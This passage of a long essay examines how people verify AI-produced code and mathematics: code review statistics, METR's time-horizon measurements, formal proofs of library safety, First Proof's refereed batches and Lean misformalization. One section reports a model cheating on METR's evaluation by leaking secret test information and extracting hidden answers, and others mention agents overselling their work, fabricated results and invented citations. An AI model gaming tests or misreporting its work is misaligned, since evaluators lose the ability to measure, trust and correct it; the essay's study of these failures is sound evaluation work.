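| Nobody | 61% | 29% | 35% |
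| AI agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| People only | 4% | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 12% | 24% | 14% |

In the shared projects, a person commented on 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the people's. So the low rate of human review mostly reflects open-source practice, where a lot of code is accepted without discussion. The content of the comments differed more. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work in these projects were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with 2 percent on human work. The remaining comments aren't all review either, since they include remarks like "thanks". The counts also miss anyone who read a change carefully and approved it without writing anything.

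In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 percent more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Reviewers may have examined the AI-generated code more closely, or the code may have been worse.

AI reviewers are so far a doubtful substitute for human ones. Developers adopted 16.6 percent of the changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5 percent of those that people suggested. A gap that large suggests much of the AI advice wasn't worth taking, although adoption doesn't measure accuracy, because developers can ignore good advice. In 94 percent of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed an agent's code, it was reviewing its own work, which makes shared mistakes even more likely than on the panels of AI judges.

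### How well people review it

Programmers say they are stricter with AI code than with code written by people. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61 percent said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If they still had doubts after reviewing a change, 44 percent would block it if it came from an AI, and 19 percent if it came from a person. With AI code, respondents were also less willing to rely on test coverage and more likely to want to reason through the critical cases themselves.

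Another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found the largest difference for refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does. Asked about changes that had passed all automated checks, 146 respondents were less willing to accept an AI's refactoring than a person's, and 21 were more willing. This makes sense, because a refactoring is correct only if the code's behavior stays the same, and tests check only some of that behavior. But the question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, which probably exaggerated the difference.

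Reviewers appear to become less strict with agents' code over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, and the agents' changes did not get smaller. The study's explanation is that reviewers became habituated as their workload grew, which fits the experiments on rare targets.

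A more charitable explanation is that these reviewers may have learned which tasks to give an agent, and the changes they approved really were better. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know which approved changes were faulty, and approval rates don't include that information.

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four short pieces of code, three of which contained two or four planted bugs. Each piece was labeled with the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Engineers rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when they thought a senior engineer had written it, but the AI label made no detectable difference.

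The experiment measured ratings and numbers of comments, not the share of bugs that reviewers found. But some participants left no comments on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. The participants were experienced reviewers, and most review code several times a week or more, though they had less reason to care about a snippet in a study than about code they would have to maintain.

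An experiment by Singh and colleagues, which Rahman and colleagues summarize, comes closer to measuring false acceptance. In it, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision, which was sometimes wrong. Again, it made no clear difference whether the revision was labeled as coming from a person or an AI. But developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex, so review may become less reliable as agents take on larger jobs. Zhong and colleagues also found that adopted AI suggestions increased the size and complexity of code more than adopted human suggestions did.

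The maintainers in METR's study accepted 68 percent of the human patches their projects had once merged, which gives an estimate of the true acceptance rate. Some of the other 32 percent may have deserved rejection under current standards. Even so, competent reviewers will often disagree about the same change, which limits how precisely anyone can train or test a model against their verdicts.

### Judging a long project

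The human patches in that study changed about 17 lines of code on average. An agent that works for a day may change thousands, and a reviewer may not have time to read them all. The reviewer can try out the finished program, read a sample of the code, or rely on the agent's tests and summary. Trying out the program shows whether the main features work, but it is a poor way to find security holes or early design decisions that will make later changes difficult. Relying on the agent's account is even riskier, since Redwood Research's author reports that agents oversell their work on large tasks.

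Evaluators of AI models face the same problem when they try to measure how long a task a model can handle. METR (2026) reports a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. To find it, researchers fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. If $T$ is the length of a task, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log T)}},$$

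and the horizon is the length at which this equals one half, $T=e^{a/b}$. The number $b$ measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on nearly all the long tasks, $b$ is close to zero and small changes in the data can move the horizon enormously. The results on the longest tasks therefore matter a great deal, and there are few of them. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more.

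In June 2026, METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and could not get a usable number, because the model kept cheating. In some tasks it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The estimate then depended on what to do with those attempts:

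| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | none given |

None of the three ways to score a cheated task is obviously right. Counting it as a failure treats the model as unable to do the task honestly, when it may just have found a shortcut. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving it out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR didn't consider any of the resulting figures a robust measurement, and the highest is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks to measure reliably.

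This makes the two frontiers hard to compare. The capability frontier covers tasks that a model completes *correctly*, so measuring it requires a working check. Here the check stopped working, and estimates of the same model's ability differed by a factor of at least 24. A reported gap between what models can do and what people can verify may be too large or too small, because evaluators also have to verify what models can do. In training, the same shortcuts would have earned the model a reward.

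METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. It based this judgment on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this review did not change its conclusions. OpenAI's own documentation for the model also mentions cheating on tasks and fabricated research results, according to the trade publication R&D World.

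METR was somewhat reassured that it had caught the cheating. It could read the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI had avoided training the model on the content of that reasoning. Such training would have encouraged the model to conceal its intentions. But if a later model cheats less often in such tests, evaluators will have to work out whether it has become more honest or better at hiding its cheating. METR thinks a test before release can't settle that, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

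### Proving things about code

The checks described so far either test a sample of a program's behavior or rely on a person's opinion of the code. A formal proof can cover every possible input. The programmer, or now the model, writes a precise statement about the program and a proof of it in a language that a computer can check step by step. Kleppmann (2025), a computer scientist, argues in *Prediction* that this suits language models particularly well, because the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and the model can try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

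Labor used to be the obstacle to formal verification. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse).

The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs and check whether it crashes. However long a fuzz test runs, it tries a negligible fraction of the possible inputs, because the number of different files of up to 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. The project automatically turned existing fuzz tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input below 64 megabytes could make the program crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic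 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and also rule out memory-safety errors, a common source of security holes.

The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET (2026). That is too much for people to read, but a proof checker can verify it. While working on the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, and it is now listed in the public register of security vulnerabilities. This work is the best evidence in this section that people can expand what they are able to check. They can now be more certain of the proven properties than any team of reviewers could have made them, and the same kind of model that writes the code did the work.

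The guarantee covers only the parts of a library that the fuzz tests exercise, however, so a function without a fuzz test remains unproved. The test programs do one thing at a time, while many real programs do several at once. The guarantee is limited to code compiled for RISC-V, a chip design less common than those in most laptops and phones. It relies on a mathematical model of the chip and the Linux operating system, and if the model is wrong, the proof may not hold on a real machine. The guarantee also doesn't rule out wrong answers, which a library can return without crashing.

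Proofs can address that last problem when someone has written down what the right answer is. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. Writing such a standard takes expert work, and people still have to check that the formal statement means the same thing as the standard. Most software has no such standard. For many of the faults that METR's maintainers complained about, such as clumsy code or disregard for a project's conventions, it isn't clear what one would try to prove.

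## Mathematics: proofs read by expert referees

Mathematicians mostly write proofs for one another, in ordinary language mixed with formulas, and they leave out steps they expect a specialist to fill in. Such a proof can't be run like a software test, so a journal asks a referee, a specialist in the same field, to read it and recommend whether to publish. This takes half a year or more for a typical proof, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, while an AI model can now write one in under an hour.

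### How a referee reads a proof

The referee compares the theorem with the question it is meant to answer, identifies the key steps in the proof, and tries to justify each one. If the proof relies on a published theorem, the referee looks it up and checks that it applies. If a claim seems doubtful, the referee looks for a counterexample.

Experts can spot the error in some wrong proofs almost at once. In June 2026, specialists refereed AI-written proofs for First Proof, the project that tests models on solved but unpublished problems. One submission, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, began with two inequalities. A referee considered what happens if both boxes grow by a factor $c$. The left sides grow by $c^4$ and the right sides by $c^5$, so neither inequality can hold for boxes of every size.

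Other mistakes are much harder to find. A different submission had to show that a randomly fluctuating system has at most one long-run equilibrium. It was written as a complete proof and correctly identified the key step. For that step it cited a theorem as if it covered every starting state, although the theorem allows a set of exceptions with probability zero. Mathematicians can often ignore such exceptions, but here they were the central difficulty. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, remark that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

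A polished wrong proof takes as long to read as a correct one until the referee finds the mistake. Clumsy writing is often a sign that a human author is confused, but language models write fluently whether or not the argument works. A referee who finds a gap may still have more to do, because the missing step may be true. In a proof about matroids, structures that generalize the idea of independence in algebra, an AI system presented a crucial claim as a known fact. It cited two sources, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the claim was probably true and spent a lot of time working out how someone might prove it.

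### First Proof's first two batches

The first batch, in February 2026, was an open experiment. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own research. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each question, and kept the proofs encrypted for about a week. They said that only human experts could grade the answers.

But they had no marking scheme and didn't verify how much help the AI systems got from people. OpenAI tried all ten problems with an internal model and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review.

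For the second batch, the organizers ran the tests themselves and recruited referees. They chose ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. The people who wrote the problems first tried them on several leading models, none of which solved any of the ten. Four systems then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which answered a single prompt per problem. The other three, built at universities, were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and have it check and revise its work. Technical errors left one system without an answer to one problem, so the referees had 39 submissions to grade.

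Thirty specialists, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. They didn't know which system had written which proof, and each proof got two or three reports. The editors combined these into one of four verdicts:

- *essentially flawless*, where any complaints are about style;
- *minor revisions*, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- *major revisions*, for a flaw that would take significant work to fix;
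- *reject*, where the strategy isn't clearly salvageable.

Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions decided by asking whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the problem without anyone reviewing the correction. A correct, comprehensible proof was rated no lower than minor revisions, even if it was badly written or missing citations.

Nature described this as the first test to combine research-level problems, answers absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians. The verdicts in the report add up as follows:

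| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

The top two verdicts counted as a pass. By that standard 17 of the 39 submissions passed, and at least one system solved seven of the ten problems. No system made substantial progress on the problem about four-dimensional boxes, though ProofCouncil spent $951 on it. Momus's developers reported that technical faults had corrupted some of its runs.

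One of the seven solved problems shows why grading by answer key wouldn't have worked. The task was to find the probabilities $p$ for which a certain inequality about weighted coin flips always holds. Nobody knows the full answer, and the authors' proof covers values of $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. ProofCouncil instead proved the inequality when $p$ is one divided by a whole number and for another family of values that appears to be new, and it ruled out every value between $\tfrac13$ and 1 except $\tfrac12$. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so a partial answer quite different from the authors' counted as a solution.

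### Where the referees hesitated

The published summaries describe referees disagreeing or wavering over at least three verdicts. One referee called a proof in computability theory essentially flawless, while the other wanted minor revisions because some statements were hard to understand. The referees of the matroid proof with the false citations debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected it. A referee of a proof about von Neumann algebras, a subject related to quantum theory, placed it between rejection and major revisions. The proof's strategy would work, but it cited a paper for the main technical result and gave no hint of how to apply that paper.

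None of these disagreements was over whether an answer passed or failed. That is encouraging about expert judgment, though the referees could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their reports weren't fully independent. Scientific American reported that some answers were borderline, so it gave the best system's score as "six or seven".

The referees' most useful finding was that the AI proofs tended to explain routine steps in meticulous detail and pass quickly over the most difficult ones. One proof included a justification of the identity $(d-1)-b=d-b-1$. Another was clearly written and spent a long time on easy material, but covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph that appealed to "standard arguments". In two submissions on the coin-flip problem, the whole argument depended on a pair of lemmas that the cited papers don't seem to contain. A slightly weaker form of one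 of these lemmas is close to an open conjecture.

GPT-5.5 Pro's attempt at the boxes problem was the most blatant case. It quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem. All three referees noticed, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found nothing wrong with the rest.

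This pattern makes spot checks unreliable. Suppose a proof has 50 steps and one of them is wrong. Someone who checks ten steps at random has a 20 percent chance of finding the error, and will otherwise see only careful, correct steps. Only someone who knows the subject well can tell which part is hard and go straight to it.

Poor citations slow down checking even when the mathematics is right. One correct proof was harder to check because it listed the right papers in its bibliography but never cited them in the text, where it called some recent results "standard". Several solutions to a geometry problem borrowed heavily from a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem. Two of them reused the paper's labels without citing it. The referees still passed both because the mathematics was correct, but they said a journal would probably have rejected one of them immediately.

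Nobody planted errors in the proofs, so First Proof gives no estimate of the referees' false acceptance rate. The withheld solutions give some protection. Two submissions tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, so they had to be wrong however convincing the argument looked. But if every referee missed a subtle gap in a proof with the right conclusion, that proof counted as a success.

### Penalizing wrong proofs

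In the second batch, a system lost nothing by submitting a bad proof instead of none. The referees had to grade it, and Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, told Scientific American that grading AI solutions was "kind of a painful, thankless task".

The organizers changed the incentives for the third batch. Referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (First Proof, *Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). On the correctness scale, which ran from −1 to 1, wrong proofs could score below zero, while blank pages and results presented as partial scored zero.

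If a right proof earns 1 and a completely wrong one earns −1, a proof with probability $q$ of being right has an expected score of

$$q-(1-q)=2q-1.$$

This is better than a blank page only if $q$ is above one half. With a penalty of $c$ for a wrong proof, the break-even point is $c/(1+c)$. Organizers who wanted only proofs with at least a 90 percent chance of being right would have to set $c$ at 9. Any such rule also depends on the AI system having a fair estimate of $q$, and the proof about random fluctuations was presented as complete when it wasn't.

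Five systems took the test in early October. The ten problems had human proofs of up to 12 pages, and 30 referees graded the results over two days at Carnegie Mellon. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports the scores and counts a problem as solved if the referees' average for correctness was at least 0.5. ProofCouncil, now using newer models, solved nine problems. GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven, while MerLean, an academic harness built partly on Astra, solved four, so adding a harness doesn't always help. Siege, a harness from Anthropic, solved three. Humanize, which used the downloadable Chinese model Kimi K3, solved none.

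First Proof reports that Siege left some of the ten problems unanswered. This spared the referees from reading proofs that might have been wrong. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten, so the referees had to read three unsuccessful proofs, but it solved more than twice as many problems as Siege. A system that declines to answer saves referees' time, but if it declines too readily, it withholds proofs that would have passed.

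Good exposition is also still rare. First Proof (2026) reports that about a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative average scores for exposition. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. Astra's ten answers cost $36 in total, while Humanize's ten failures cost about $2,000.

First Proof also says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. For ProofCouncil, that comparison seems to count seven successes in June, although the referees passed only six answers and technical errors prevented a seventh. More importantly, the two batches used different problems, different limits on the length of the human proofs and different marking schemes, and only the later one gave systems a reason to leave a problem unanswered. Pooling the results into one success rate would hide these differences.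 Ten problems is also a small sample. A system that solves seven could have a true success rate of anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent on similar problems.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, after the third batch's tests had finished and before the referees met, OpenAI published far more mathematics than First Proof had graded all year. The release contained 372 results in 722 manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that an unreleased model wrote the manuscripts and that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

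According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 with published results are roughly one in eleven. The company considered 63 percent of those 372 problems to be fully solved and had solved special cases of another 27 percent. It supplied the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders have little information about how the other proofs came about or how many attempts failed.

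*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection of the results in computer science and related fields, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Unformalized results are those without a version that a computer can check.

Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on a construction that the same error had invalidated. By October 10, another 14 proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

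Those 17 are about 2 percent of the manuscripts. Specialists can't have read most of 722 research papers in four days, so the figure is not an error rate and reflects how much checking had happened more than how many proofs were wrong. The withdrawals also show that errors can come in groups, because one manuscript may build on another. A referee who approves the later manuscript without reading the earlier one may approve an unsupported result.

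People's papers contain mistakes too. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) reports a search for counterexamples to claims in 656 papers posted before August 2026 on arXiv, where mathematicians share unrefereed work. About 6 percent had a central claim that needed reworking, and another 30 percent had an error that was simple to fix. OpenAI's manuscripts could turn out better or worse than that, and three withdrawals in the first day aren't enough to tell which.

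### Too few experts, or experts who cannot judge

First Proof suggests that the immediate problem is a shortage of experts. Given two days, the three specialists assigned to each problem reached clear verdicts on nearly every proof, including those that used different methods from the known solution.

The second batch also gives a rough idea of how long refereeing takes. Thirty people working for two days is 60 days of expert work for 39 submissions, or about a day and a half each. At that rate, refereeing all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, or around five years for one person working full time. Excluding the 42 percent of results with a complete computer-checkable proof would still leave roughly 640 days, assuming each result has about the same number of manuscripts.

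This is probably an underestimate. First Proof limited submissions to 12 pages, and each referee typically read several answers to the same problem, so they only had to understand the question once. The organizers also had a human proof for comparison. OpenAI's manuscripts address previously unsolved problems, and a referee would have to start from the beginning on each one.

Mathematicians also can't divide the work equally among themselves, because even a large number of them would not be much help with a specialized proof outside their fields. A referee of one submission on von Neumann algebras said that only a limited number of experts could understand it as written, and that such an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it properly.

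It is harder to say whether experts could judge these proofs given enough time. First Proof doesn't test this, because its organizers chose problems that people had already solved with short proofs. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on the harness of that name, describes a more realistic case, in which the harness produced a solution to an open problem contributed by one of its developers. Three outside experts judged the results new and the argument "likely correct". They and the developer have since verified most of the proof while preparing a follow-up paper. They could evidently check it, but it took more than one reading. This was also a single result, and the developer who contributed the problem had a strong interest in getting it right.

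Few of OpenAI's manuscripts will have such motivated readers. In its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work. Some mathematicians will want the answers anyway, and the results they want will probably get careful readers first. Money could help get the other results checked, and First Proof already gives its referees modest research funding, but training a specialist in a narrow field takes years.

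## Mathematics: proofs checked by computer

A computer can check a proof line by line, which is the slowest part of a referee's job, if someone writes the proof in a language it can process. Until recently, writing proofs this way took so much labor that few mathematicians tried. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents converted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By November they needed 30 hours. Nobody will read 13 million lines, so readers need to know exactly what the computer has checked.

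### What a proof assistant checks

Lean, the program OpenAI used for the formal proofs discussed below, is a *proof assistant*. A formal proof in Lean involves four things:

1. **Definitions** fix what each term means. Many come from Mathlib, a shared library whose definitions the Lean community has reviewed. Authors can also write their own, known as local definitions.
2. The **statement** is the theorem itself, written as a formula that uses those definitions.
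3. The **proof** is usually a list of instructions, such as "argue by induction" or "apply this lemma". Lean expands them into a complete chain of elementary steps.
4. The **kernel**, a small program at the core of Lean, tests every step against fixed rules of logic and accepts or rejects the whole.

An author can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or assume an extra axiom, so a careful user also asks Lean to list any gaps and added axioms. It doesn't matter whether a person or a model wrote the instructions, because the kernel checks the steps those instructions produce.

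The kernel has no information about what the author meant to prove. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that some fixed number of colors is enough for every map, if neighboring countries must have different colors. Write $C(M,k)$ for "map $M$ can be colored with $k$ colors". The claim is

$$\exists k\ \forall M\ C(M,k),$$

meaning that there is a number $k$ that works for all maps. A model translating the claim into Lean swaps the first two symbols:

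$$\forall M\ \exists k\ C(M,k).$$

The second statement lets each map have its own $k$, so the proof takes one line, which gives every country its own color. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the statement is true, but the statement no longer includes the hard part of the original claim.

The mistake can also be in a definition, where someone who reads only the theorem won't see it. Suppose the statement is in the right order, but the file defines neighbors as countries that share a border of positive area. A border is a line and has no area, so no two countries are neighbors, and one color is enough for every map.

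A *misformalization* is a formal statement that differs in meaning from the original claim. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites a real case, much like the swapped symbols, from Flyspeck, a careful project to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres. The argument bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius $r$ by $\pi/\sqrt{18}+c/r$. The intended claim used the same constant $c$ for all packings, but the proof let $c$ depend on the packing. This slip did little harm, since for any single packing $c/r$ still shrinks to zero as the ball grows.

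### Validity, fidelity and significance

Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three things people may mean when they call a proof verified. *Validity* means that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel checks this. *Fidelity* means that the formal statement, with all its definitions, matches the question mathematicians were asking. Checking this requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean. *Significance* means that the result is new, important and fairly described, which mathematicians in the field judge over time.

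According to an argument adapted from Fetzer's 1988 critique of program verification, a computer can only ever check validity (whether a proof establishes a formal statement), not fidelity (whether that statement matches the informal question). To check by machine that a formal statement $S$ matches an informal question $Q$, one needs a formal version of $Q$, called $S'$, to compare it with. But then someone has to check that $S'$ matches $Q$, which is the original problem again. The chain can end only when a person judges that some formula means what mathematicians have in mind.

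### OpenAI's ten August proofs

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI published solutions to, or major advances on, ten long-standing problems. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalized each result in Lean.

Kallel and El Louadi found that the proofs take up 20.6 megabytes and the statements 55.6 kilobytes, so anyone who trusts the kernel can skip the proofs, which are more than 99 percent of the material. The statement about Connes's rigidity conjecture is 223 lines long, which they call an afternoon's work for the right reader.

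But those few pages are hard to read. The twelve statement files contain 218 local definitions for 38 theorems. The file on the closest vector problem, a question that matters for cryptography, has 40 of them, including its own versions of a Turing machine and the complexity class NP. A reader has to compare each definition with the standard meaning, because any could contain a mistake like the one about borders. OpenAI recorded the review status of the whole collection as "agent-reviewed" and mentioned no human readers, though people may have read the statements too.

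Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with an OpenAI result from May. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than $n$, and more slowly than $n^{1+\delta}$ for any fixed $\delta>0$. A model found arrangements that exceed this expected growth by a fixed power of $n$. On the day of the announcement, Noga Alon, Timothy Gowers and others posted a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and traced its main ideas to earlier work. Mathematicians accepted the result within weeks. They had not done the same work on the August result on Connes's conjecture, which was still in dispute four weeks later. Kallel and El Louadi think this work explains the difference.

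It may have helped, but the comparison is between an unusually smooth case and the most disputed of the ten August results. The May construction took less than five pages, according to Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, and mathematicians who posted a digest on the same day must have seen the argument beforehand. A result can also have both kinds of check, as the May result has had since a programmer using the name plby published a Lean proof of it in *Erdos90*.

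### Where the Connes dispute stands

Connes's conjecture is about groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. From a group $G$ they can build another object, its von Neumann algebra $L(G)$, and different groups can have the same algebra. Connes conjectured that this never happens for countable groups with two properties (Weisstein, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*). One is a kind of rigidity called property (T). The other, called ICC, requires the group to be infinite and every element except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates. OpenAI's model constructed an infinite list of different groups that have both properties and share one algebra.

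Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that these groups were not ICC. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, and others found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution named on it seemed to exist only as a website. Some onlookers asked language models which side was right. Kallel and El Louadi, writing at the end of August, took no position.

They report that the formal theorem includes the ICC condition explicitly and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel's check already covered the point raised in the objection, and the accepted proof shows that groups with the required properties exist, even if the written manuscript explains it badly. An expert still had to check the other definitions. For example, the file defines property (T) using only representations on spaces up to a certain size. That looks harmless for countable groups, where small spaces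 are enough to reveal any failure of the property, but a reviewer has to know this to accept the definition.

Later work has removed most of the doubt. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, gives a separate counterexample, found mainly by AI systems under Zhou's guidance and drafted before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine a commutative group $D$ with a second group $H$ that acts on it. The algebra depends on how $H$ moves the points of a probability space built from $D$, and it can lose part of the structure of $D$. OpenAI's model used this by choosing two versions of $D$ that give equivalent movements. Only one version contains elements of order four, so the groups differ although their algebras agree. Zhou instead kept $D$ and $H$ the same and changed how $H$ acts on $D$.

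*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results in September and found no confirmed substantive error in any main theorem. Only one assessment covered the Connes result, and it was favorable. Zhou's example is enough to show that the conjecture is false, even if OpenAI's proof has a flaw. Nobody has independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger result, the infinite list, which is supported only by the Lean proof and the single assessment.

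The audit also describes how human checking can go wrong. A reviewer reported an error in the proof about quantum games, with an argument that looked sound. But the reviewer had refuted a formula that wasn't in the paper, because software extracting the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed a probability of failure into a probability of success.

### When results arrive faster than audits

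Kallel and El Louadi use a simple capacity argument to explain why they expect more disputes like this. Let $B$ be the monthly budget for generating results, $g$ the cost of one formally proved result, $H$ the expert hours available each month, and $a$ the hours an expert needs to audit one statement. Then

$$\text{results arriving}\le\frac{B}{g},\qquad \text{results audited}\le\frac{H}{a}.$$

Suppose a lab spends \$100,000 a month and each result costs \$1,000. Ten specialists can each spare eight hours a month, and an audit takes 16 hours. If everyone works at full capacity, the backlog grows like this:

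| Situation | Results per month | Audits per month | Growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Results cost half as much | 200 | 5 | 195 |
| Twice as many specialists | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Audits take half as long | 100 | 10 | 90 |

The assumed cost may be too high. OpenAI put the computing cost of finding the August solutions at roughly \$2,000 in total, or about \$200 each, though this leaves out writing them up and formalizing them. (Kallel and El Louadi treat \$2,000 as an upper limit for each problem.)

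The formula somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it assumes that the model has an endless supply of problems it can solve and that every result needs an audit. Kallel and El Louadi also claim that the total work per result doesn't fall when a computer checks validity, which is hard to reconcile with their measurements. A referee has to understand the definitions and follow the whole proof, but with a Lean proof the expert only has to understand the definitions.

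The time per audit, $a$, can also change. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist, so that experts have fewer local ones to check. They also want journals to name and credit whoever audits a formal statement.

### Can machines check fidelity?

If AI models could do much of the audit, $a$ would fall much further. The evidence on misformalization shows that people need the help. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka et al., 2026) reports that Formal Conjectures, a collection of 3,604 formal statements, had merged 511 fixes for misformalizations by October. That is about one fix for every seven statements, though some statements may have needed more than one.

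Their own dataset is a better test because they made it much more carefully. Over ten months, they wrote formal versions of 50 main theorems from a leading mathematics journal by hand, then reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra audit the files. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formal statements, all of which had passed expert review. For another seven, the formalization was fine but the published theorem lacked an assumption. One paper, for example, didn't rule out the case where a certain quantity equals 1, which makes its logarithm zero and the claimed inequality false. The team checked the models' findings and fixed the files, and nobody has found another misformalization since the release.

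Part of this audit can be fully mechanical. The prompt asked the models to test special cases and to look for easy proofs or disproofs of the formal statement. If a theorem is true and Lean accepts a disproof of its formal version, the formal version must be wrong. A proof that is far too short, like the one that gives every country its own color, is also suspicious.

AI auditors still miss a lot. Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LeanReviewBench*, asked six models whether 197 formal statements from real projects expressed the claims they were meant to. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 82.7 percent correctly and misjudged 34. Its true accuracy may be lower, because another OpenAI model proposed the reference verdicts and a person reviewed only the uncertain ones. Any mistake the two models shared would be scored as correct unless the reviewer caught it.

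*FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison of models with people. Experts had labeled half of its 300 formal statements faithful to the source. On rechecking, Zhao and colleagues decided that 56 of those 150 were unfaithful, which brought the number of unfaithful statements to 206. By that count, the experts had missed 27 percent of the unfaithful statements. A model missed 36 percent when it simply gave its opinion, and 22 percent when it had to match every assumption and conclusion with a passage in the source. Zhao and colleagues designed the matching method and also set the standard for rechecking, so the ranking may favor that method.

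The stricter audit also raised more false alarms. It rejected 39 statements that the experts had originally labeled faithful, while the simpler audit rejected eight. Zhao and colleagues accept this because a false alarm requires one more attempt at the formalization, while later theorems may build on a mismatch that nobody noticed.

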